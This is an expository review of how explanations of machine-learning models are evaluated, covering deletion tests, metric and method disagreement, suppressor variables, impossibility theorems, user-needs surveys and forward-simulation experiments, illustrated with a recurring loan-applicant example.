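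Picard and colleagues found no existing replacement for removed parts of an image that took away information without also producing images unlike anything the model had seen in training. When the model's output falls on such an image, the cause may be the missing information or just the unfamiliar image. With most replacements, the model still confidently recognised some object after the entire photograph had been replaced. Insertion rankings looked much steadier, but 80% of the methods' insertion scores came from these unnatural images. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement, computed separately for each model, that improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping images similar to the training data.

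Related inputs cause another difficulty. When a test removes income but leaves in rent and postcode, the model may recover much of the lost information from them. *MCIR* (2026) mentions this as a possible reason why different methods' deletion curves converge, but notes that the curves alone cannot confirm it.

### Disagreement between metrics and between methods

Even with an agreed replacement, two reasonable metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another lender adds 30 points towards refusal if an applicant's address, phone number or both are on a fraud list, and 20 points for missed payments. An applicant with all three problems has 50 points. Two possible explanations each name a single input.

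| Explanation | Points if only the named input stays | Points if only the named input goes |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 30 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 |

A *sufficiency* metric keeps only what the explanation names and checks how much of the output survives, so "address" wins. A *comprehensiveness* metric removes what the explanation names and checks how much of the output disappears, so "missed payments" wins. (Removing the address achieves nothing, because the phone number is on the list too.)

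Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between these two metrics and a third, which checks how well attributions predict changes in the output. They argue that the metrics test different claims, rather than measuring one quantity badly. For example, the explanation "address" could mean that the address was enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on it, and only one of these is true. Somebody therefore has to decide which claim the explanation makes.

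In lending, that decision affects what applicants find out. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that selects the reasons in a refusal letter by their Shapley shares. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the unnamed problems would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, because ranking inputs by what happens when each one changes alone would fail in cases like the fraud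 list.

Metrics can disagree often. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to written explanations from four language models. On one set of questions, the metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

Explanation methods also disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign.

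Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k inputs that two explanations share. When the lender compares Ruth with the average applicant, her two most important inputs are missed payments and income. They become missed payments and debt when it compares her with the borderline borrower. The two explanations share one of their top two inputs, so feature agreement with k = 2 is 1/2.

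One study compared six explanation methods on criminal-justice, credit, news and image data. On a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. Two methods that scored patches had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

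Some of this disagreement comes from the methods measuring different things about the model, not from error. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline. The two pairs disagreed with each other. Picard and colleagues' proof divides the methods into the same two groups, those that are optimal for noise and those that are optimal for zeros.

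But users may not know this. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

Using a single method doesn't remove the problem if inputs are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs for a single model can be faithful, complete and stable under retraining at once. If two inputs contain nearly the same information, the model may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after the next, so their order in the ranking can flip up to half the time.

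### Credit for inputs unrelated to the outcome

An attribution can also describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a reading of 140 might be normal at 70 but 20 points too high at 30. A good model therefore has to adjust for age, even though age alone doesn't predict who is ill. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

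A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the outcome but improves a model's predictions. The simplest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to the outcome y and x₁ = y − x₂. The model x₁ + x₂ predicts y perfectly and gives both inputs a weight of 1. Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input), Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to suppressors.

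A deletion test will not expose this, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so an attribution that credits x₂ looks faithful. An interpretable model doesn't solve the problem either, since people can misread the weight on x₂ in its formula. Researchers can detect the problem only with data in which they know which variables are related to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced a benchmark of this kind, and many popular methods performed poorly on it.

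The attribution is right for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs before deleting the rest. But it does not support a doctor's conclusion that age is a risk factor. An auditor who sees a large weight on sex in a hiring model and concludes that the model favours men makes the same mistake, because the model may be using sex to remove a bias from another input. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state which conclusions a method supports before they build it. Their evidence makes a strong case for that, but not for discarding attributions used only to find out what a model computes.

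### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that even conclusions about the model can be unsafe. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline, as Ruth's add up to −28.
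- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. She sees an attribution of −5 for income, relative to the average applicant's £35,000. In the lender's formula, each extra £1,000 adds a point. In a more complicated model, going from £30,000 to £31,000 could lower her score by a point, before it rises by 6 points between £31,000 and £35,000. Her attribution would still be −5, because the score at £30,000 would still be 5 points below the score at £35,000. She therefore can't tell from the attribution alone whether a slightly higher income would help.

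The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in an input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the attributions. Let *sensitivity* be the rate of correct answers that the rule guarantees when the output rises, and *specificity* the rate that it guarantees when the output falls. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

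Two assumptions are necessary. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as £35,000 is for Ruth. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave differently near the user's case than further away, as moderately sized neural networks are. The user knows nothing else about the data or training that would rule out the awkward models.

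The guarantee concerns the worst case, and a lender might never train a model with such a dip. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the input's immediate neighbourhood, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

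The theorem still leaves several ways to learn how a model responds to changes in its input. If the model is linear, like Ruth's lender's, the attributions show how it responds. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, over 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether a fairly smooth model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. A developer could easily do this, but Ruth could not unless the lender let her query its system.

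The provider could also do the checking and pass on the result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching to each explanation the range of inputs over which it holds. In the paper's loan example, the applicant learns that saving 100 Deutschmarks would lead to approval, that saving more would also work, and that opening a current account or changing jobs might invalidate the advice. The theorem shows that an attribution lacks this information, and a counterfactual on its own lacks it too.

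### What the metrics are good for

Technical metrics are better at exposing bad explanations than at certifying good ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two such tests for heatmaps that explain image classifiers. One test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. The other retrains the model on shuffled labels, which removes any real relationship between images and labels. If the heatmap stays much the same after either change, it cannot be describing what the model learned.

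The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the model's weights or training data, although they had performed very well on other metrics. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that such heatmaps can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, and then tests whether its own method depends on the model's weights.

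*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on tasks designed to control for this. Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but not conclusive evidence against it. Passing shows only that the method avoided one particular fault.

Another quick check is to compare an explanation's ordering of pixels with a random one. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) did this for models that inspect manufactured parts, using deletion area, where lower is better. One model's heatmaps scored 0.544, slightly worse than the 0.508 for pixels removed at random. Another model's heatmaps scored 0.221, compared with 0.480 for random removal. An engineer with only the first model's heatmaps would do well to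 look for a bug or try another method before showing them to anyone.

Metrics also let researchers compare many methods quickly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* scored its methods on 1,000 images, which would be laborious for volunteers. But the comparison is fair only if no method has a built-in advantage. That work optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly, so a high score on them is weak evidence that its explanations are better in other respects. The study of electricity faults warns that one of its metrics may favour methods that hide parts of the signal, because the metric also hides parts of the signal.

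### How rarely researchers involve people

None of these scores measures what a user understands. Baer and colleagues ran a test with people to see whether more faithful explanations improve understanding, but such tests appear to be rare.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested evaluation by people. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported a human study of some kind. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part.

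The figure is best treated as a minimum. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". It would also have missed a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Workshop papers and work in other languages were left out too. The 18,254 papers also include some that did not need a human study, such as those using explanations to make scientific discoveries.

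Suh and colleagues argue that even if the estimate were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which Nauta and colleagues found that about one in five evaluated explanations with users. The two figures describe different sets of papers, but by either figure, most research on explanations does not test them on the people they are meant for.

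## Surveys of what each use requires of an explanation

Anyone who tests an explanation on people first has to decide what to test for. Faithfulness, stability and brevity can conflict, and an explanation detailed enough for a regulator may be too long for a busy loan officer. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the main case for contextualised evaluation, which means judging an explanation by the criteria that matter for a stated usage context.

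Finale Doshi-Velez, one of Liao's co-authors, had co-written the scheme of three levels of evaluation five years earlier. That scheme leaves open how to choose a simplified task or a computed score when a test with real users costs too much. Liao and colleagues propose choosing a test that measures the criteria that matter most for the intended use, and they asked 67 people which criteria those were.

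### Six usage contexts

Liao and colleagues listed six usage contexts based on earlier research, some of which studied AI systems in real use. The examples here come from Ruth's lender.

| Usage context | What the person wants to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Find and fix the model's faults | A developer asks why the system refuses reliable borrowers |
| Capability assessment | Learn what the system can and cannot do before relying on it | A new loan officer checks whether the scores work for the self-employed |
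| Decision support | Make a decision with the help of an output | The loan officer decides on Ruth's application |
| Adapting control | Learn how the system uses data, in order to adjust its behaviour | A manager changes the settings for first-time borrowers |
| Domain learning | Learn about the subject from patterns the system has found | An analyst studies why people default |
| Model auditing | Check that the system meets standards of fairness, security and privacy | A regulator checks whether the lender treats men and women differently |

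The list sorts people by purpose instead of job, because people in any job may want to look for bias or improve a model. Later work gives some support to this choice. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that stakeholder groups were not always clearly distinct. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts people by role, into developers, operators, validators and subjects, but acknowledges that a developer may become a validator during an audit.

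Ruth does not appear in the table. Liao and colleagues left out contesting a decision, which they considered a later objective and not part of a person's immediate interaction with an explanation. Their loan scenario is about the loan officer. Dhar and colleagues include the people a decision affects and recommend counterfactuals for them, but they base this on argument, not a survey. The ratings below therefore don't show what a refused applicant needs.

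### How the surveys worked

For the first survey, Liao and colleagues invited 25 researchers who had published substantially on XAI and asked them to pass the invitation on. Thirty-five experts took part, 22 of whom described themselves as "very knowledgeable" about XAI. Each considered one of five AI applications, which advised on investments, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or a defendant's risk of reoffending.

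The experts then saw a page for each usage context. One page described an investor who is new to an AI adviser and wants to understand its risks and limitations before deciding whether to use it. For each context, the experts rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important"). Two experts skipped the model improvement context because they had no experience developing models.

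The second survey had 32 crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all with some financial assets. They considered only the investment adviser. They were given just five contexts because few of them would have known how to improve a model. Most knew little or nothing about XAI, so they first practised on a film recommender. For each of the 12 criteria, they chose which of two explanations met it better, and they had to get at least half right. Liao and colleagues excluded another five people who had finished in under ten minutes, faster than any expert.

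The next table lists the criteria from most to least important overall, with the two groups' combined average ratings for two of the contexts.

| Criterion | What the explanation should do | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Be true to how the system produces its outputs | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Translucence | Be open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Uncertainty communication | Show how confident the system is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
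| Stability | Stay consistent across similar cases | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Interactivity | Answer follow-up questions | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| Comprehensibility | Be easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | Cover everything the system uses, or apply to many of its outputs | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Actionability | Help the person decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Personalisation | Suit the person's needs and preferences, such as the level of detail | 3.58 | 2.87 |
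| Coherence | Agree with what the person already knows about the subject | 3.43 | 3.27 |
| Compactness | Contain only what is necessary | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| Novelty | Contain something new or surprising | 3.18 | 2.73 |

Translucence is probably the least familiar of these. "With an income of £40,000 you would have got the loan" is not very translucent, because Ruth cannot tell from it how changing jobs would affect the decision. Adding "if you stay with your present employer" would fix this. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that supply such conditions systematically. Translucence differs from uncertainty communication, which concerns the system's confidence in its output. A lender's system could predict with very high confidence that Ruth will default, even though its explanation holds only under narrow conditions.

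### How the ratings changed with the use

The experts' ratings of the criteria depended on the usage context (p = 0.038). If context made no difference, about 4% of such surveys would still show differences at least this large. Liao and colleagues found no significant effect of the application, but this is only weak evidence that applications don't matter, because there were only about seven experts for each application (35 experts across five applications).

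Completeness changed most between the two contexts in the table, from 4.28 for auditing to 3.34 for decision support. This makes sense because a regulator who sees only part of the lender's system may miss the part that breaks the law, while a loan officer with Ruth's file needs only what bears on Ruth. One expert commented that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, which is usually not the aim in decision support. Knowing how certain the system is matters more there, because it helps the user judge when to be extra careful.

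Comprehensibility mattered most when people wanted a quick answer. It scored 4.24 for capability assessment but 3.72 for adapting control. Another expert pointed out that users have time to stop and think when adapting control.

Stability ranked first for domain learning and second for model improvement, scoring 4.27 in both. The first result fits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remarks about stability better than the second does, since they expected someone debugging a model to want to see its quirks. The experts may have been thinking of explanations that change for no good reason, which would make faults harder to find.

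Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall, at 4.31, and was clearly rated highest for auditing. For capability assessment it ranked fourth, at 4.10, behind three criteria that each averaged 4.24. Liao and colleagues conclude that, for this use, people will give up some faithfulness to get an explanation that is easier to understand. The ratings don't quite show this, because 4.10 is still high and respondents didn't have to give anything up. Testing it would require a survey that makes people choose between a clearer explanation and a more faithful one.

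The high ratings for translucence and uncertainty communication are harder to dismiss. Both ranked in the top three overall for experts and for users, yet few XAI methods offered either. Liao and colleagues argue that researchers shape their field by choosing what to measure, and that this choice depends partly on values. If a field scores only faithfulness and stability, researchers have little reason to build methods that show users the limits of an explanation.

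Experts and users disagreed most about personalisation, which users rated 3.88 overall and experts 3.14. Part of the gap arises because only experts rated the model improvement context, but their average over the five shared contexts is still only about 3.23. The difference was largest for adapting control, where users rated personalisation 4.09 and experts 2.94. Experts placed more value on interactivity in that context and in decision support.

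Liao and colleagues suggest that users may want a system to provide a suitable explanation straight away, whereas experts imagine a user asking questions until the answer is clear. They also warn that the two groups may have understood the terms differently. Another possible reason for the gap is that all the users were thinking about their own investments, while most of the experts were considering something else.

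### Turning the ratings into a score

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A researcher would score an explanation method on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance in a given context, and add up the results. A low total would be a warning against using the method in that context. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the answer between 0 and 1:

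score = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the lender is choosing between similar past cases and feature attributions, and scores both on four criteria. The scores are invented, but the weights are the combined ratings from the surveys.

| Criterion | Past cases | Attribution | Weight for decision support | Weight for auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
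| Completeness | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Uncertainty communication | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| **Weighted average, decision support** | **0.620** | **0.566** | | |
| **Weighted average, auditing** | **0.583** | **0.584** | | |

Past cases do better by about 0.05 for decision support. They do worse for auditing, as contextualised evaluation would lead us to expect, but only by about 0.001, which is too small a difference to justify a lender's choice of explanation method.

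The weights are too similar. Each of the four criteria gets between 21% and 28% of the total weight in both contexts, so the scores stay close to a plain average (0.600 for past cases and 0.575 for attributions). The rating scale contributes to this, because a criterion that everyone rated "not important" would still get a weight of 1. If we subtract 1 from every rating, attributions score higher than past cases for auditing, 0.587 to 0.577, which is slightly more convincing but still close.

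A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. An explanation that scored 0 on faithfulness and perfectly on the other three criteria would have a weighted average of 0.72 for auditing, well above both of the lender's options, even though a regulator would learn nothing true about the system from it. A regulator would do better to set a minimum for faithfulness first and compare only the explanations that reach it.

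A newer framework, presented in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), separates the uses more sharply. It scores explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combines the scores differently for three kinds of stakeholder. One total is 60% auditability and 40% traceability, and another is 60% comprehensibility and 40% actionability. Before any adjustment for context, counterfactuals get 2.4 on the first total and 5.0 on the second, while extracted rules get 5.0 and 2.6. The differences are large because each of these totals uses only two of the seven properties. The property scores come from a synthesis of the literature, with some adjustment for the domain, so these gaps aren't evidence that real auditors and users would disagree this much.

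Weights can also be set without regard to how an explanation will be used. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) merges several explanations into one, weighting each by how it ranks on complexity, stability and faithfulness. The merged explanation may well be more robust, but a regulator and a loan officer would get the same one.

### Comparison with technical metrics

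Contextualised evaluation starts with what someone needs from an explanation, which may turn out to be a property that nobody knows how to measure. Researchers who use technical metrics instead start with a property that a formula can capture and hope that it matters to someone.

| | Technical metrics | Contextualised evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | One property of an explanation, such as how quickly the output falls when the top inputs go | How well an explanation meets the criteria that matter for a stated use |
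| What it assumes | The formula captures the property, and the property matters to the user | People can tell what they will need, and researchers can measure it |
| What it costs | Mostly computing time | A survey for each new context, then a measurement for each important criterion, often with users |

The survey ratings can help a researcher decide which metrics to compute. A deletion test is a reasonable place to start for an explanation meant for auditors. But computed metrics cover only part of the list. Liao and colleagues point to existing metrics or ways of quantifying faithfulness, completeness, stability and compactness. They knew of no established measure of uncertainty communication, and they recommend asking or observing users for most of the rest.

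*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) shows the same gap from the technical side. It reviews the properties of explanations that a formula can describe, and sorts nearly all of them into robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. The first three correspond to stability, faithfulness and compactness in the surveys. Translucence and uncertainty communication, which people rated second and third overall, have no category of their own. The surveys' 12 criteria left out homogeneity, though an auditor would surely care about it. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people, for instance as faithful for women as for men.

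The survey used in contextualised evaluation is inexpensive. Liao and colleagues paid crowd workers $6 each, and most took 20 to 40 minutes. The next step, measuring comprehensibility or actionability for every explanation method under consideration, is more expensive. This may help explain why evaluation without people still dominates XAI research, as *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports.

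Knowing which criteria matter for a use can at least improve the simpler tests. In decision support, a loan officer needs to recognise when the system is likely to be wrong. Forward simulation, in which volunteers predict the system's output, does not test this, because they can correctly predict a refusal without knowing how uncertain it was. Buçinca and colleagues also found that results on such simplified tasks are a poor guide to success on real ones. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain, then checking whether they are right. This would take no longer than forward simulation and would test a skill the loan officer needs.

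### Overlapping criteria and small samples

Liao and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including relatively small samples, and advise caution with the numbers. The broad contrasts, such as completeness mattering more for auditing than for decision support, appeared in both groups and seem fairly reliable, unlike the exact order of criteria that are a tenth of a point apart.

They also acknowledge that the criteria overlap. A compact explanation is often easier to understand, and one that agrees with what people already know is less likely to surprise them. They reply that these links and conflicts are why it makes sense to ask about priorities, since no explanation can do well on every criterion. That is a good reason to rank the criteria, but not to combine them in a weighted sum. If comprehensibility, compactness and personalisation all partly measure how easy an explanation is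 to read, the sum counts that quality three times.

This overlap may explain why compactness was rated second to last overall, at 3.22. But when respondents to the survey in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) described in their own words what they valued in explanations, they included brevity and simplicity. Liao and colleagues suggest that comprehensibility may express what people want better than compactness does. People probably like short explanations mainly because they are easier to follow.

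### Stated needs and actual performance

The most serious objection to these surveys is that people may be wrong about what would help them. Liao and colleagues accept that opinions may not match behaviour and call for experiments. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which Doshi-Velez also co-wrote, makes the same criticism and reports such an experiment.

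The researchers compared four versions of feature attribution. One was as faithful as possible. The others were sparse (mentioning few inputs), robust (changing little between similar cases), or both, and as faithful as those limits allowed. The researchers first used small decision trees as simulated users to predict which version would work best for each task, then tested the predictions on people. To keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, they set the tasks around the health of imaginary aliens and presented the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher". Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten people for each combination of task and explanation.

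In a small audit task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait to make a diagnosis. They did best with the faithful explanations, because the other versions could leave out small influences on the diagnosis. This agrees with the surveys, in which faithfulness clearly ranked first for auditing.

In another task, participants had to say whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. They did best with robust explanations, though across all participants the advantage was significant only over sparse ones. The risk score followed a long trend with small wiggles. A faithful explanation described the wiggle at the alien's current measurement, while a robust one described the trend, which was more useful for predicting the effect of a larger change. Ruth has a similar problem when she asks whether earning more would help. The most faithful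 attribution might not be the most useful to her, and this could not have been learned from any of the six usage contexts.

So the best property depended on the task, which is the central assumption of contextualised evaluation, but the evidence is patchy. Tests with simulated users had predicted 17 differences between explanations. Only 7 appeared among all the participants, and none went the other way. When Nofshin and colleagues looked only at the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 appeared. That figure deserves less weight, because removing the low scores after the test makes the groups less varied and differences easier to detect.

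An explanation can have the right property for a task and still not help someone who hasn't worked out how to use it. In one condition, some participants got nearly all 30 questions right, while others scored around 15, about what they would get by guessing.

The experiment also found that when participants had to predict a diagnosis under time pressure, those in the better-scoring half did better with sparse explanations than with the most faithful ones. People answering a survey at leisure may underestimate how much they will want a compact explanation when they are in a hurry.

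### Later attempts to revise the priorities

Twenty researchers at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany started from the surveys' contexts and criteria. In their report in *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly criticise the criteria as too technical and list missing ones, including trust, reliance, mental effort and how well the person and the AI perform together. Liao and colleagues had deliberately excluded these because they wanted to rank the qualities of an explanation, not the effects of using it. But a lender deciding whether to give its loan officers explanations will mainly want to know about the effects.

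For auditing, the seminar participants prioritized fidelity, stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, the auditor's actual understanding, and the auditor's trust in the system. Fidelity and coverage match two of the three highest-rated criteria in the surveys. Translucence, which survey respondents rated second for auditing, is not on the seminar's list, although something close to it is among the seminar's priorities for model improvement.

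The seminar participants also treated auditing and capability assessment as one context. The survey ratings are a reason to separate them, because completeness scored 4.28 for auditing and 3.45 for capability assessment, while comprehensibility scored 3.60 for auditing and 4.24 for capability assessment. The participants reached their list by discussion and did not collect new ratings, so where the list and the surveys disagree, both reflect expert opinion.

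*XAI-Arena* (2026) had language models, instead of people, rate explanations while playing roles such as end user, data scientist and developer. The role accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity, but only 7% for faithfulness and 4% for transparency. This pattern is plausible, because simplicity, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader. But a language model playing an end user may only reproduce what people write about end users. The models also rated how good the explanations were, not how much each quality mattered, so their ratings can't confirm or overturn the survey rankings.

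User studies of explanations in healthcare have concentrated on decision support. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) sorted 82 user studies into the six contexts, with some studies counting towards more than one. Fifty concerned decision support, 24 capability assessment, nine domain learning, three model improvement, one auditing and none adapting control. The reviewers knew of no other attempt to set evaluation guidelines by usage context, and found that most studies still measured understanding, trust and performance whatever the explanation was for. Only three of the 82 studies examined how people with a particular health condition responded to explanations.

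## Experiments in which users predict what the system will do

Surveys can show what people want from an explanation, but not what they learn from one. To find that out, researchers often use forward simulation, in which people predict a system's output for cases they haven't seen. If Ruth understands how her lender decides, she should be able to predict which of her neighbours would get a loan.

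### How the test works

Participants usually start with training cases. For each one, they see the input and an explanation, guess the output, and then learn what the system decided. In the test, they predict the system's output for new cases without feedback. Some experimenters also withhold the explanation during the test, which affects what a good score means.

A participant who sees Ruth's attribution during the test can subtract her 28 missing points from the average applicant's 68, get 40, and correctly predict a refusal without learning anything about how the lender would treat anyone else. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hid the explanations during the test to prevent this. Another solution is to use explanations that show people where to look but don't contain the answer.

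The score also needs a baseline. If a system gives two possible outputs equally often, guessing scores 50% on average. But if a lender refuses four applicants in five, anyone can score 80% by always predicting a refusal, so experimenters usually balance the test cases. In a short test, some people will also score well by luck. On 20 two-way questions, about 6% of people who guess every answer will get at least 14 right, though only about 0.6% will get at least 16.

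Participants' prior knowledge can also inflate their scores. One of Colin and colleagues' tasks used a model that labelled photographs as huskies or wolves. They chose the photographs so that the model mislabelled half of them. A participant who relied only on recognising the animals would therefore predict the model's labels no better than chance.

If experimenters have dealt with all of this, a score well above chance shows that the participant has picked up some regularity in the system's behaviour, though not necessarily the one the system uses. Someone might predict most of the lender's decisions from the applicants' cars, although the formula doesn't include cars. A low score may mean that the explanation was poor or that the participant misread a good one. People who can predict a system do not necessarily make better decisions with it.

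### How correct a heatmap has to be

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful explanations make people better at forward simulation. They generated curves of 200 points that wander up and down at random. To each curve they added a 30-point peak (Class A) or valley (Class B), which could be anywhere. Because the random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, participants could not easily tell by eye which one determined the class.

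A heatmap over the curve highlighted a peak and a valley in the same way, so participants could not tell the class from the heatmap alone and still had to look at the curve. They had the heatmap for all 40 predictions, the first 20 with feedback and the last 20 without.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, were in four groups. One group saw the highlighted stretch exactly over the peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. These shifts were small, since a 70% overlap means moving the highlight nine points along a 200-point curve.

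| Heatmap correct | Participants | Mean accuracy (chance is 0.5) | Average correct out of 20 | Named the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 13.8 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 10.9 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 10.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated drop at 85% was 0.066, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.017 to a loss of 0.148, so the real effect could be zero or about three extra mistakes in 20.

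Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 0.10 in participants' accuracy, or two extra mistakes, when the correctness of the explanations fell from 70% to 55%. They take this as a sign of a threshold below which additional errors in an explanation stop mattering. These numbers alone are weak evidence for a threshold, because participants at 70% were already within 0.044 of chance and would have had to do worse than guessing to lose another 0.10.

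With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 answers right, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15. So worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

Many people who predicted well could not describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the real rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Abstract curves are hard to put into words, so some of these people may have understood more than they wrote down. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas, and did not mention the curve.

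Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% agreed, although that group did barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly almost not at all when they were not.

### Why the curves were synthetic

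Researchers cannot make a real heatmap exactly 70% correct, because nobody knows the true explanation of a real neural network's output. Deletion scores would not solve this, since they depend on the replacement value. Baer and colleagues built the curves themselves, so they knew where the right answer was and could move the highlight by a chosen amount without changing anything else about the heatmaps' appearance. Participants also had no experience with such curves to rely on, whereas they would have had some with photographs of animals.

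This design makes the experiment less realistic. It involved no AI model, only labels that the researchers presented as an AI's decisions. The rule concerned one short stretch of each curve, whereas a real system may combine many features. The heatmaps were wrong only by being shifted sideways, but real methods may scatter importance across irrelevant inputs or consistently assign it to the wrong ones. It is also unclear where existing methods would fall on the scale from 55% to 100%, because their scores vary with the metric.

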